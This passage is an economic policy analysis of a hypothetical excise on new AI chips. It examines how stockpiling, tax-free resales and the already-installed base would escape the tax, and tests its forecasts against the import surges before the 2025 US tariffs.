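# Starting a tax on AI chips: stockpiling, used chips and the chips already installed

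## What an excise on new AI chips taxes and what it leaves out

An excise on AI chips is a tax that a government charges on each new chip when a firm makes, imports or sells it. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and an accelerator carries out thousands of these at once, while a general-purpose processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and Google and Amazon design their own. Operators install the chips in racks of servers and run them for several years.

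An excise is a tax on one kind of good, while a general sales tax covers most of what shops sell. The United States has excises on gasoline and cigarettes, and the cigarette tax is meant to discourage smoking (Marquette Law School, 2025). An excise can be a fixed sum per unit, such as a gallon of gasoline, or a percentage of the price.

### Taxes on sales and taxes on ownership

An excise on sales is a flow tax, which falls once on each new unit when it enters the market. A stock tax falls on units that somebody already owns, either once or every year.

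The United States already has stock taxes that apply to AI chips. Many states tax data-centre machinery and equipment as property, according to the Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, while most exempt servers from sales tax, which is a flow tax. In 2025 Henrico County, Virginia, raised its rate on data-centre computers from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of assessed value. The AI Now Institute's *Institute Aggressive Taxation on Hyperscaler Data Centers* presents this increase as a model. At the new rate, the owner of a chip assessed at $40,000 owes $1,040 for the year, and owes tax again the next year on the chip's new assessed value. An excise would tax the same chip only once, at its first sale.

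Writers on AI taxes define stock and flow taxes differently. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) calls any levy on GPUs and data centres a stock tax. He keeps "flow" for taxes on what the machines produce, such as tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. He would therefore class a tax on new chips as a stock tax, although it is a flow tax in the sense used above.

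### Who has proposed taxing chips

No country appears to have a general excise on AI chips as of early December 2026. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* described governments as keen to tax AI but unsure what to tax. The United States has come closest with its 25% duty of January 2026, but the duty covers only a narrow range of advanced chips and exempts those imported for American data centres (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, says President Trump's deal with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD works as an export tax. The deal applies only to sales to China.

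Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, has compiled the longest list of proposals. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes two chip taxes. One is a tax on computer equipment and the other is a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Data-centre operators, chip importers and chip exporters would pay them. Ramzanali does not recommend any of the 34 over the others. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests higher taxes on computer chips such as GPUs, mainly through value-added tax (VAT). A higher VAT would cost data-centre companies little, because businesses can usually reclaim the VAT on what they buy. An excise has no such refund unless the law creates one.

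The former presidential candidate Andrew Yang has called for a tax on computing power, which is a looser idea than a chip excise because it could apply to hardware, hours of use or electricity. Members of the US Congress have mostly proposed taxing things other than chips. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise on the energy that data centres use, and Representative Greg Casar a tax on tokens. In August, Senator Ron Wyden released a white paper, Wyden (2026), that includes an excise on data centres.

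Supporters say that AI companies pay little tax and get large tax breaks. They also say that a tax could check these companies' power or, in the words of the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, be a "sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. Among opponents, *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that chips are an input to other firms' production, so taxing them raises costs all the way down the supply chain. Opponents also expect investment to move abroad, as *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag 2026) argues.

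The most careful case against taxing AI hardware comes from the economists Anton Korinek, who holds an unpaid advisory post at the AI company Anthropic, and Lee Lockwood. Their article for general readers, *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), compares such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". The working paper behind it (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives the reasoning. Computing hardware is reproducible capital, meaning that firms can always build more if the return is good enough. A tax on the ordinary return makes them build less, so the economy produces less of everything that uses the hardware. A government that needs money does better to tax what people finally consume. Korinek and Lockwood therefore rank compute taxes as a secondary option while humans remain the main consumers, for use if something limits consumption taxes. Their ranking changes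 in a later economy where AI systems absorb a growing share of output for their own purposes, because consumption taxes would miss that share and a tax on the systems' capital would reach it.

According to Korinek and Lockwood's working paper, a one-time tax on existing capital does not discourage investment if nobody saw it coming, because the investment has already been made. They still set the idea aside as impractical, because owners would call the tax expropriation and investors would doubt any promise never to repeat it. By the paper's theory, an excise on new chips taxes the wrong thing, since it falls on purchases firms can still cancel and spares the chips they already own. This objection is strongest when the aim is revenue. If a government wants fewer new data centres, it is trying to discourage investment, so purchases are the right thing to tax.

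Raising revenue and slowing AI are conflicting aims in any case. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, observe that an AI tax heavy enough to cut use sharply also shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably slows AI very little. Early buying undermines both aims, because the treasury loses the tax on every chip that buyers bring forward, and data centres get more chips, sooner, than if the government had announced nothing.

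### What escapes on the first day

The excise applies only to new AI chips sold from the day it takes effect. It does not cover three groups of chips.

Some of the chips that the tax leaves out are ones that buyers rushed to get before it started. A firm that knows the starting date can buy chips beforehand that it would otherwise have bought afterwards. This is stockpiling, which tax officials and economists also call front-running, front-loading or forestalling. It is limited by the carrying cost, which is the cost of keeping an unused chip for a year, including interest, storage and lost value. The lost value matters a good deal for accelerators, because chipmakers bring out better ones while the unused chip is in storage.

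An excise on new chips also leaves out resales, because it applies only to the first sale. A data-centre company can therefore sell its three-year-old accelerators to a smaller firm free of tax, and the smaller firm gets computing capacity that competes with new, taxed hardware.

The installed base, meaning all the accelerators already running in data centres on the starting date, is by far the largest group. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, because a plain count would treat an old chip and a much faster new one as the same. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. A large part of the base belongs to the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. An incumbent is any firm that owns many accelerators when the tax begins, and it will have paid no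 excise on them.

A government can do more about some of these gaps than others. Buyers stockpile in response to the tax, and how much they stockpile depends on the rate and on how much warning they get. The chips already installed would be there with or without the tax, and no starting date would bring them under it. Resale is only partly a response to the tax, because a second-hand market already exists and taxing new chips gives buyers one more reason to use it.

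All three gaps exist because chips last. A driver can fill the tank the night before a gasoline tax goes up, but will be buying taxed fuel within a week or two, and burnt gasoline can't be resold. Cigarettes keep for months, so a smoker can stock up on cartons, but they run out too. The untaxed stock of such goods is small compared with a year's sales, and people soon use it up.

Accelerators are different because a year's sales join a stock that took several years to build. If a chip works for five years and buyers purchase the same number every year, only a fifth of the chips in use will have been taxed one year after the tax begins, and the last untaxed chip will retire at the end of the fifth year. The taxed share rises faster when purchases are growing. If they double every year, 16 of every 31 chips in use will have been taxed after the first year, just over half. Stockpiling slows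 the turnover because each purchase that buyers bring forward to avoid the tax replaces a taxed chip with an untaxed one.

### Four chips under one tax

A hypothetical tax makes the gaps easier to measure. The government announces a 10% excise on 1 January, and it starts on 1 July. An accelerator costs $40,000 before tax, so the tax on it is $4,000. Sellers pass all of it on, and the buyer pays $44,000. In practice, a seller with a wide profit margin might absorb part of the tax by cutting its price, which would give buyers less to gain from buying early. Assuming full pass-through keeps the sums simple and makes the reason to stockpile as strong as the rate allows, so long as sellers do not also raise their prices before the tax starts.

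The first chip was installed the previous year. Its owner paid $40,000 for it and owes no tax on it, on 1 July or later. The tax affects the owner only when the chip wears out or becomes outdated, because a replacement costs $44,000. Until then, a newcomer would have to pay $4,000 more per chip to match the owner's hardware.

A second chip sits in a warehouse. The firm that owns it had planned to buy it in September, when its new building would have power, but bought it in May instead. The firm paid $40,000 and avoided $4,000 of tax, but it has to pay four months of interest and storage, and the chip loses value by September. Buying early saves money if those costs total less than $4,000. A government can remove the gain with a floor stocks tax, a one-time tax that charges inventories held when an excise begins or rises the same amount as new goods. If that tax covers buyers' warehouses as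 well as dealers', the firm owes $4,000 on 1 July and still bears the costs of buying early.

A cloud company ordered the third chip in March for delivery in August. Whether the company pays $40,000 or $44,000 depends on which event the law treats as the sale. If the law uses the delivery date, the chip is taxed, even if the company agreed on the price before the excise became public. If it uses the order date, the chip is untaxed, and so is any other chip ordered by the end of June, including chips not yet made. Orders take up no warehouse space and don't go out of date as stored chips do, so a rule based on order dates could let far more chips escape the tax than physical stockpiling would.

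A start-up buys the fourth chip second-hand in October from a data-centre operator that bought it new two years earlier. Suppose the chip would have sold for $20,000 without the excise, half the price of a new one. The start-up owes no excise on the purchase, but it may still pay more than $20,000 because new chips now cost more. If buyers still value the used chip at half the price of a new one, its price can rise to $22,000. The extra $2,000 goes to the seller, who has never paid the excise, and the treasury collects nothing from the sale.

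Of the four chips, only the one on order can be subject to the excise itself, and only under one reading of the word "sale". The other three can train or run a model just as well.

A government planning such a tax has to deal with these chips in order. It first forecasts how many purchases buyers will bring forward, and it can test the forecast against the rush of imports before the American tariffs of 2025 and against buying ahead of other taxes and bans. Once the forecast has passed those tests, the government can choose the starting date and the rules for orders already placed, and then decide whether to tax the inventories that remain on that date. Next, it needs separate rules for used, rebuilt and re-imported chips. It can then judge how far the tax reaches the firms that already own most of the hardware, and whether it should tax the installed base directly.

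## Forecasting how many chips buyers will bring forward

In the simplest case, a firm will need one more accelerator some time after the tax begins and has nowhere to run it until then. If the firm buys it on the last day before the tax starts, the carrying cost grows with every month the chip sits idle. Buying ahead loses money once that cost exceeds the tax saved.

### The break-even wait for an idle chip

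To find that point, let r stand for interest, δ for the chip's loss of value and s for storage, including insurance, each as a share of the chip's price per year. Holding a chip for T years costs (r + δ + s) × T of its price. The saving is the tax rate τ, but only if the tax really takes effect, which the buyer thinks will happen with probability p. Setting the expected saving equal to the cost gives the longest wait worth paying for:

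T = pτ / (r + δ + s)

For the example tax, suppose interest is 8% a year, loss of value 25% and storage 2%. Carrying a $40,000 chip then costs 35% of its price a year, which is $14,000, or about $1,170 a month. The $4,000 of tax saved covers about 3.4 months of that cost, so a firm that is sure the tax is coming saves money by buying early any chip it will need before the middle of October.

The firm that bought in May for a building due to open in September spent about $4,670 on four months of carrying costs, about $670 more than the tax it avoided. If it had waited until the end of June, it would have paid for only two months and come out about $1,670 ahead. Buyers who can choose when to buy will therefore buy as late as possible before the tax starts. But sellers can't deliver everything in the last week of June, so some buyers have to take their chips sooner and pay more to hold them.

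Loss of value matters most in this calculation. If the chip keeps its full value, the carrying cost drops to 10% a year and the break-even wait grows from 3.4 months to 12. That assumption would have looked odd a few years ago, but chip rents have recently risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, although the chip was then about four years old. 龙's article *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the rent for the newer B200 rose from $4.29 an hour in January to $6.01 in October 2026.

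A chip is worth what it can still earn, so rising rents hold up its resale value for a while, but they can't do so for its whole life. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), and these newer chips give buyers a reason to pay less for older ones in warehouses. Estimates of δ, the yearly loss in value, differ widely, so a forecaster should run the calculation with several values.

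If buyers think the tax has only a 50% chance of passing, both waits halve, to 1.7 months and 6 months. A firm that buys while the bill is before the legislature pays the carrying cost even if the bill fails. It might do better to wait for the vote and buy afterwards, though that is safe only if chips are still available then. The formula leaves out this option.

The formula is approximate in other ways:

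- It adds up the costs without compounding. The exact version is T = ln(1 + pτ) / (r + δ + s), which gives 3.3 months instead of 3.4, and 11.4 instead of 12. The gap widens at higher rates. For a 50% tax the simple formula gives 17 months and the exact one 14.
- It assumes that value drains away steadily, whereas a chip can lose a lot in the week a better one goes on sale.
- It relies on full pass-through and on steady prices before 1 July.
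- It applies one interest rate to every buyer, though a start-up borrows at a higher rate than Microsoft does.

To go from one chip to the whole market, the forecaster needs to know how purchases would have been spread over the first year. If they were spread evenly, the first 3.4 months would account for 29% of them. If the rate of purchases doubled over the year, the share would be 22%, because more of the buying would come later. Doubling is plausible, since Nvidia's second-quarter revenue was 106% higher than a year earlier (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*).

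These shares describe what buyers would like to do. Assuming an even rate of purchase, sellers could satisfy every buyer only by delivering 9.4 months' worth of chips in the six months between the tax's announcement and its start, 57% more than planned. If chips lost no value, sellers would have to deliver 18 months' worth, three times as many as planned.

### Chips that can start work at once

A firm with electricity and an empty rack can use a new chip immediately, so the chip needs no storage and earns money from the day it is switched on. If y is the chip's yearly income after running costs, again as a share of its price, the yearly cost of buying early falls to r + δ − y. With interest at 8% and loss of value at 25%, a chip that earns 23% of its price each year costs 10% a year to own early, and the break-even wait is 12 months. Once net income reaches 33%, or $13,200 a year on a $40,000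 chip, buying early has no net cost, so there is no break-even wait and the firm should buy straight away whether or not a tax is coming.

Rents in late 2026 are probably well above that level. At $6.01 an hour, a chip rented out all year brings in about $52,600. If the example chip earned that much, buying early would be profitable until running costs reached three quarters of the rent. The figure somewhat overstates what owners typically earn, because it is a price for immediate rental from smaller cloud companies, and most rentals run for six months or longer on privately negotiated terms. Even so, $4,000 of tax equals only four weeks of rent at that price. A firm that could plug in a chip today would gain far more from the rent than from avoiding the tax, so it is presumably already buying as many as it can.

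For such firms the forecast depends on what stops them from buying more: the supply of chips, electricity or money.

### How many more chips could sellers deliver?

An accelerator consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and sits right beside the processor. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia and many others, and joins them to the memory using an advanced packaging method called CoWoS. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Two months later, packaging capacity was still short, and so was capacity for TSMC's two most advanced production processes (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Nvidia and Apple held most of the capacity.

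Memory has also been scarce. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis listed high-bandwidth memory among the parts in short supply and said contract prices for two common kinds of ordinary memory were four to five times their level a year earlier.

Six months' notice is too short to change much of this. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report on TSMC's October earnings call, the company has about 25 building projects under way, but its second Arizona plant will not reach volume production until the third quarter of 2027, and an additional plant in Tainan not until the first half of 2028. Nvidia is also paying to expand packaging, chip testing and the supply of substrates, the thin boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine. The extra supply is expected in 2027 and 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*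 (Uko, 2026). In November Nvidia announced further agreements on substrates (NVIDIA, 2026). Some of these are to expand production at existing factories, which is quicker than building new ones.

Meanwhile, buyers face a long queue for chips. In spring 2026 providers were quoting June or July for new installations of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, and customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis, which gathered these reports, helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it knows the market well but has some interest in making it sound urgent. Nvidia also indicated on its August earnings call that production could fall about $100 billion short of what customers need next year, as Martin reported. By November its commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion, according to Shilov. That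 total exceeds a year of revenue at the latest quarterly rate of $115.8 billion, though it is not an order backlog.

### Chips waiting for electricity

Some buyers have chips that they can't switch on. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke of this problem in November 2025, and the fullest account since then concerns Amazon. *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (TechSpot, 2026) summarises internal emails seen by Business Insider. According to the emails, Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion more every month after that. Some racks went to warehouses because their intended data centres lacked the electricity to run them. One Amazon team complained that it had no clear forecast of when all the racks would be installed.

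Amazon used to pay for racks only once they were in a data centre, so suppliers had to finance them until then. Under a new procedure called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership sooner. 龙 attributes the change to competition for Nvidia's chips, since a rack left with a supplier might go to another buyer. An Amazon spokesperson called storing the hardware near its final site "best business practice".

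Amazon faced no threat of a chip tax, so the case shows that a large buyer will bear carrying costs just to be sure of getting its chips. At the 35% rate used above, storing $3 billion of racks costs about $88 million a month, while a 10% excise on the same racks would come to $300 million. A tax would give buyers who already buy early another reason to do so. But Amazon would have bought these racks early anyway, so they belong in the baseline, and counting them as a response to the tax would exaggerate the rush.

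Electricity takes longer to arrange than chips. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in just under two years, according to *AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction from satellite images and permits. A firm that hears of the example tax in January can't have a new building running by July unless work on it is already far along. Amazon has 44 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in development in the United States, more than three times the 13.9 gigawatts it operates, and still expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027. In west Texas it is short of plumbers and electricians and is paying for housing so workers can live on site for two or three years.

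Most chips that buyers bring forward would therefore sit idle, at least for a while, and the 3.4-month limit applies to them. The few exceptions are chips for buildings that will have spare power before July.

### Whether buyers can find the money

Finance limits the biggest buyers less than smaller ones, though more than it used to. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, was minus $7.6 billion over the year to the second quarter of 2026, and one of its executives expects it to stay negative for the next few years. In October the company was reportedly planning to sell $8 billion of AI chips and lease them back (Deutscher 2026, *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back*). Bringing forward 3.4 months of its reported rack deliveries would cost about $10 billion, more than that sale would raise.

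In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Firms can borrow the difference, however, and Epoch's August study of Anthropic concluded that finance was unlikely to be the first constraint on the growth of computing capacity. But a lender may refuse to finance a smaller cloud company's racks if they will earn nothing for months.

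### Who keeps the tax saving when chips are sold out

Suppose sellers can deliver 600,000 chips between January and the end of June, and customers already want 800,000. The government then announces the tax, and customers now want 1.1 million, but sellers still deliver 600,000. The announcement has added 300,000 unfilled orders and hardly any chips, so it mainly affects the price and who gets served first.

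If sellers charge up to $4,000 extra for delivery before July, buyers pay about the same before and after the tax starts, and sellers keep the saving. A buyer who would have to store the chip will offer less, because holding it would use up part of the $4,000. If sellers keep the price at $40,000, the saving goes to the buyers at the front of the queue. The treasury loses no extra revenue in either case, because the same 600,000 chips would have been sold before July anyway.

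Past shortages suggest that sellers would take a good part of the $4,000 a chip. When memory became expensive in early 2026, server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis, and some operators delayed or dropped projects as a result. Nvidia has revised its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year in response to rising costs. TSMC may also take a share. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes the company as increasingly open about its bargaining power. This evidence doesn't show how the firms would divide the money, but a buyer without special standing should not count on keeping much of it.

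Sellers would have a reason to hurry even if they absorbed the tax. A chipmaker that keeps its price at $40,000 including tax receives only $36,000 once the tax starts, so it gains $4,000 on each chip it can ship by 30 June. Seller and buyer together save the same amount by moving the sale forward, however they split the saving. A forecaster should therefore look for sellers rushing shipments as well as customers ordering early.

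Even in a sold-out market, sellers can make some extra deliveries by running down their inventories and speeding up chips that are nearly finished. World output may be fixed for six months, but sellers could still send a larger share of it to the country with the tax by serving that country's customers first and making the others wait until July. The import rush before the American tariffs of 2025 gives some idea of how far such a shift can go.

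The buyers best placed to benefit have cash and signed supply contracts, and a few also have empty space with power. Amazon can pay for racks months before it uses them, and it recently obtained more of TSMC's advanced capacity for its own chip designs. Access also depends on which buyers the seller favours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, closely watches how the company allocates chips among its cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. A start-up that rents its computing power has no chip order to bring forward. If Amazon takes an earlier delivery slot from a small cloud company, that company gets its chips after 1 July and pays the tax on them, so the rush can help incumbents even when it doesn't reduce tax revenue.

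### Low, middle and high forecasts

Buyers will bring forward as many chips as they want, up to the number of extra chips sellers can deliver before the tax starts. Multiplying the number brought forward by the tax per chip gives the tax lost in the first year.

Suppose the country would buy 100,000 chips a month if nobody bought early. The example tax would then raise $4.8 billion in its first year, and planned deliveries during the six months of notice would total 600,000 chips. Suppose also that the law has passed, so p is 100%, and that the carrying cost is 35% a year. Buyers would then want to bring forward about 343,000 chips. The table's percentages for extra deliveries are assumptions, which a finance ministry would replace with figures from customs records and the chipmakers.

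| Forecast | State of the market | Extra deliveries possible before 1 July | Chips brought forward | First-year tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Sold out; sellers clear inventories and hurry shipments | 2% (12,000) | 12,000 | $48 million (1%) |
| Middle | Sold out; sellers also divert chips from other countries | 10% (60,000) | 60,000 | $240 million (5%) |
| High | Glut; sellers can fill every early order | More than 343,000 | 343,000 | $1.37 billion (29%) |

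The loss could in theory reach the whole $4.8 billion if chips kept their full value and sellers could deliver any number of them. Those two conditions are unlikely to hold together, because chips keep their value by being scarce and a glut would make them lose it faster. If yearly depreciation rose to 40%, the break-even wait would shrink to 2.4 months and the high forecast to $960 million, or 20% of the $4.8 billion.

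If the tax is announced in early 2027, the evidence on supply suggests that buyers will bring forward a number of chips between the low and middle forecasts. The evidence is less useful for 2028, when the new factories and packaging lines should be producing. All three forecasts also assume that the law taxes chips by delivery date. Under an order-date rule, buyers could avoid the tax by ordering early, so the limit on deliveries would not protect the revenue.

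A 10% tax may also persuade some firms never to buy certain chips, in which case the treasury will not collect tax on them. The forecaster should estimate these lost purchases and subtract them from the baseline before applying the table. Otherwise, the forecast will count the same missing chips twice.

### Signs that the forecast is failing

The price of early delivery is the quickest thing to check. If buyers offer more for chips that arrive in June than for chips that arrive in July, they are competing for a fixed supply, as in the low and middle forecasts. If they don't, and shipments are rising, sellers have found extra chips and the high forecast becomes more likely.

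Falling rents would be another warning. The Information mentions growing questions about a possible glut of AI chips next year, which would sharply reverse the shortage that Nvidia described in August. In a glut, a forecaster would have to raise both the number of chips available and the rate at which they lose value. More available chips would make the rush bigger, but faster depreciation would make it smaller, so the forecaster would have to rerun the whole forecast.

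Customs records can reveal diversion. If the country's share of world shipments jumps after the announcement, the middle forecast's 10% allowance for diversion may be too low. Warehouse stocks are harder to observe, but large buyers could report how many uninstalled chips they hold. A rise beyond what they were already storing for lack of power would suggest stockpiling.

Sales after 1 July provide the last check. If buyers had brought forward 3.4 months of purchases, sales would slump over the summer and recover in the autumn. In a sold-out market, sales should barely fall, because customers still in the queue would buy every chip produced. A fall that lasted into the following year would mean firms had cancelled purchases altogether.

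## Checking the forecast against the import rush before the 2025 US tariffs

American companies rushed to import goods before President Trump's new tariffs took effect in 2025. *Import Surges and Tariff Avoidance* (2025), a brief from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts first-quarter imports 26% above their earlier trend. A tariff is a tax on imports, and most computers used for AI training come from Taiwan or Mexico, according to *Tariffs are Already Stalling the Economy*, an article in the economics newsletter Apricitas. The rush is therefore a useful precedent for the example tax, but an imperfect one, because demand for AI hardware was also rising steeply in those months.

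### The dates that buyers faced

The Center for Global Development dates the first new tariffs, both on China, to 1 February and 3 March 2025. Each added 10 percentage points. By the end of March the administration had also raised duties on steel, aluminium and some goods from Canada and Mexico. Importers knew that Trump would announce much wider tariffs on 2 April, but they didn't know the rates. The Independent's *Companies are rushing to ship goods into the US ahead of tariffs* reported that Trump paused most of the new tariffs for 90 days a week after the announcement and raised the rate on China to as much as 145%. On 11 April the administration exempted computers, servers and many chips.

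Chip buyers still faced a possible tariff despite that exemption. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president tax imports on national-security grounds after a formal investigation. The government had opened one into semiconductors on 1 April, and Trump threatened a tariff of up to 100% for months before and after, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute. He did not fix a date or a rate, and the tariff did not come until January 2026.

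Server buyers therefore never had a deadline like 1 July in the example tax. Until April they knew when an announcement would come but not whether it would cover servers. After 11 April servers were exempt from the new country tariffs, but a chip tariff might follow in a month, in a year or never.

### Gold, medicines and servers

The rush was much larger for some products than for others. From October 2024 to May 2025, imports from Switzerland ran 218% above trend, mainly because traders shipped in gold. Imports from Ireland, where drug companies make many of their most valuable medicines, were 69% above trend, and imports from Taiwan were 31% above. The Penn Wharton Budget Model suggests that early buying is easier for valuable goods that cost little to move and store.

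The break-even formula predicts much the same order. Gold doesn't go out of date in storage, so even a small chance of a tariff can justify buying it early, whereas leaving an accelerator idle costs perhaps 35% of its price per year. The 2 April tariffs exempted gold, so traders had paid to import it early without saving any tax. US imports from Switzerland had fallen below trend by May.

The rush was also concentrated just before the date everybody knew. De Soyres, Goernemann and Machol (2025) of the Federal Reserve Board found in *Racing Against Tariffs* that exports to the United States surged most in March. They split each economy's growth into net exports, changes in inventories and domestic spending, then compared the first quarter of 2025 with the average for 2023 and 2024. In Taiwan, net exports added almost 10 percentage points to annualized growth, or roughly 2.5 points within the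 quarter, which is still very large.

Taiwanese inventories fell steeply at the same time. Across a broad set of countries, each extra percentage point that net exports added to growth came with a drop of about 0.4 points in the contribution from inventories. Exporters evidently met part of the rush with goods they had already made, as the low forecast for the example tax assumes.

The Federal Reserve note gives less support to the middle forecast, which assumes that sellers also divert chips from other countries. Taiwan's total exports rose, which would not have happened if Taiwanese firms had only redirected goods from Europe to America. They may also have redirected some goods, but national accounts can't show this.

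Monthly figures from the Penn Wharton Budget Model allow a closer comparison between medicines and electronics. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| US imports | Monthly average, Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan 2025 | Feb | Mar | Apr | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 23.9 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 50.2 | 25.6 | 27.5 |
| Semiconductors | 23.7 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 26.3 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Machinery and electrical equipment from Taiwan | 7.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 14.0 |

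Imports of medicines followed the pattern expected of a rush, doubling before the April announcement and halving straight after it. Semiconductor imports rose by much less and then dropped below their late-2024 level. Imports in the Taiwanese category, which includes servers and many other machines, kept rising after April. De Soyres and colleagues found the same contrast in their own data, with imports of chemicals from the euro area falling back sharply in April while imports of Taiwanese information technology kept rising.

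### How much duty importers avoided

In a mid-July 2025 brief, the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated that importers had avoided 22.8% of the new tariffs, or $12.6 billion. *Scott Bessent Takes Premature Victory Lap on Tariff Revenues* (Tuccille, 2025) quotes this estimate. On 22 July, Penn Wharton corrected a data problem in the brief and cut the estimate to 13.1%, or $6.5 billion, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

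The percentage is a share of what the government would have collected if importers had not changed their behaviour. The new tariffs raised $42.7 billion up to May 2025. Adding the missing $6.5 billion gives $49.2 billion, and $6.5 billion is about 13% of that.

Stockpiling accounts for only part of the $6.5 billion. The researchers fitted a trend to imports before October 2024 and worked out what the new tariffs would have raised if imports had followed it. They counted any shortfall as avoidance, whether the importer bought early, switched to a supplier in a country with a lower tariff or bought nothing. Switching was common, as imports from China fell from $42.2 billion in January 2025 to $20.7 billion in May, while imports from Taiwan and Southeast Asia together rose from $47.1 billion to $51.6 billion.

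The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues (Updated April 15, 2026)* (2026) gives a later estimate, which runs to February 2026. By then the tariffs had raised $224.8 billion, and changes in importers' behaviour had reduced revenue by $53.1 billion, or 19% of what the tariffs would otherwise have raised. Early buying before April 2025 can hardly explain why that share was still growing ten months later. Switching and cancelled purchases probably explain most of the increase, although importers also faced new deadlines during 2025.

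We can learn almost nothing about AI chips from these percentages. Servers were exempt from April onward, so firms that rushed to import them in March saved no duty. In May 2025 the average duty paid on semiconductors was only 2.3%, compared with 8.8% on all imports. The 13% figure would be a poor estimate of the likely loss from a chip excise because it mostly reflects other goods and other ways of avoiding tax.

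### Tariff avoidance or the AI boom?

Imports of Taiwanese machinery were growing fast long before the tariffs. They rose from $5.0 billion in July 2023 to $10.4 billion in July 2024, four months before Trump won the presidential election. In March 2025, the month of the supposed surge, they were $10.1 billion. Imports for the first quarter of 2025 totaled $27.3 billion, slightly less than the $27.8 billion from July to September 2024.

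The trend line used for the 31% estimate misses most of this growth because it runs from the start of 2022, averaging the AI boom with the quieter period before it. Semiconductor imports, for example, were already 34% above the fitted trend in October 2024, before the election, so tariff avoidance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The newsletter Apricitas concludes that most of the extra computers imported in the first quarter of 2025 went to AI laboratories and other technology companies rather than into inventories. It reports that computer imports, adjusted for prices, rose by more than 50% that quarter, while business investment in computers and related equipment rose 21% to a record. Drug wholesalers, however, did stockpile medicines. Their inventories grew by four times the previous record and accounted for nearly 40% of the increase in inventories across the economy.

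This evidence is weaker than it looks, because national accounts generally count a server as investment once its user has bought it, even if it is sitting in a warehouse waiting for electricity. If a cloud company bought servers early to avoid a tariff, they would still appear under investment and might not show up in the inventory figures, though a distributor's stockpile would. The computer category also includes laptops and desktops, many of which came from China and faced a more immediate tariff threat than Taiwanese servers did.

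Economists disagree about why these imports rose. The Penn Wharton Budget Model attributes the surge in imports from Taiwan to companies securing supplies before a possible semiconductor tariff. The Council on Foreign Relations post *The Trump Shock That Wasn't (At Least Not Yet)* (2025) attributes the rise in electronics imports to data-centre construction and finds that medicines and gold caused nearly all the volatility in trade. Neither calculated how much each cause contributed.

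Medicines are a useful comparison for servers because the April tariffs spared both, and both then faced a Section 232 investigation that might lead to a tax later. If fear of that tax had been driving imports, importers might have kept bringing medicines in early too. But medicine imports fell by half, while imports of Taiwanese machinery rose by 21% in April and a further 14% in May. Strong demand for AI hardware explains the difference better than fear of a tariff does.

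One reasonable objection to this comparison is that a rush for servers could have stretched over several months and looked like steady growth. A drug company can fly in many months' supply of an active ingredient at once and then stop, but servers take longer to build, and factories were already busy. The continuing threat of a chip tariff also gave buyers a reason to keep hurrying.

Growth in imports can also hide a rush. Suppose buyers would normally have imported $10 billion of servers in March and $12 billion in April, but brought $0.5 billion of the April imports forward to March. Imports would then be $10.5 billion in March and $11.5 billion in April, so they would still rise. They would fall only if buyers brought forward more than $1 billion, half of the month's growth. The fact that Taiwanese imports did not slump therefore rules out a large one-off rush in March, but not a small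 one.

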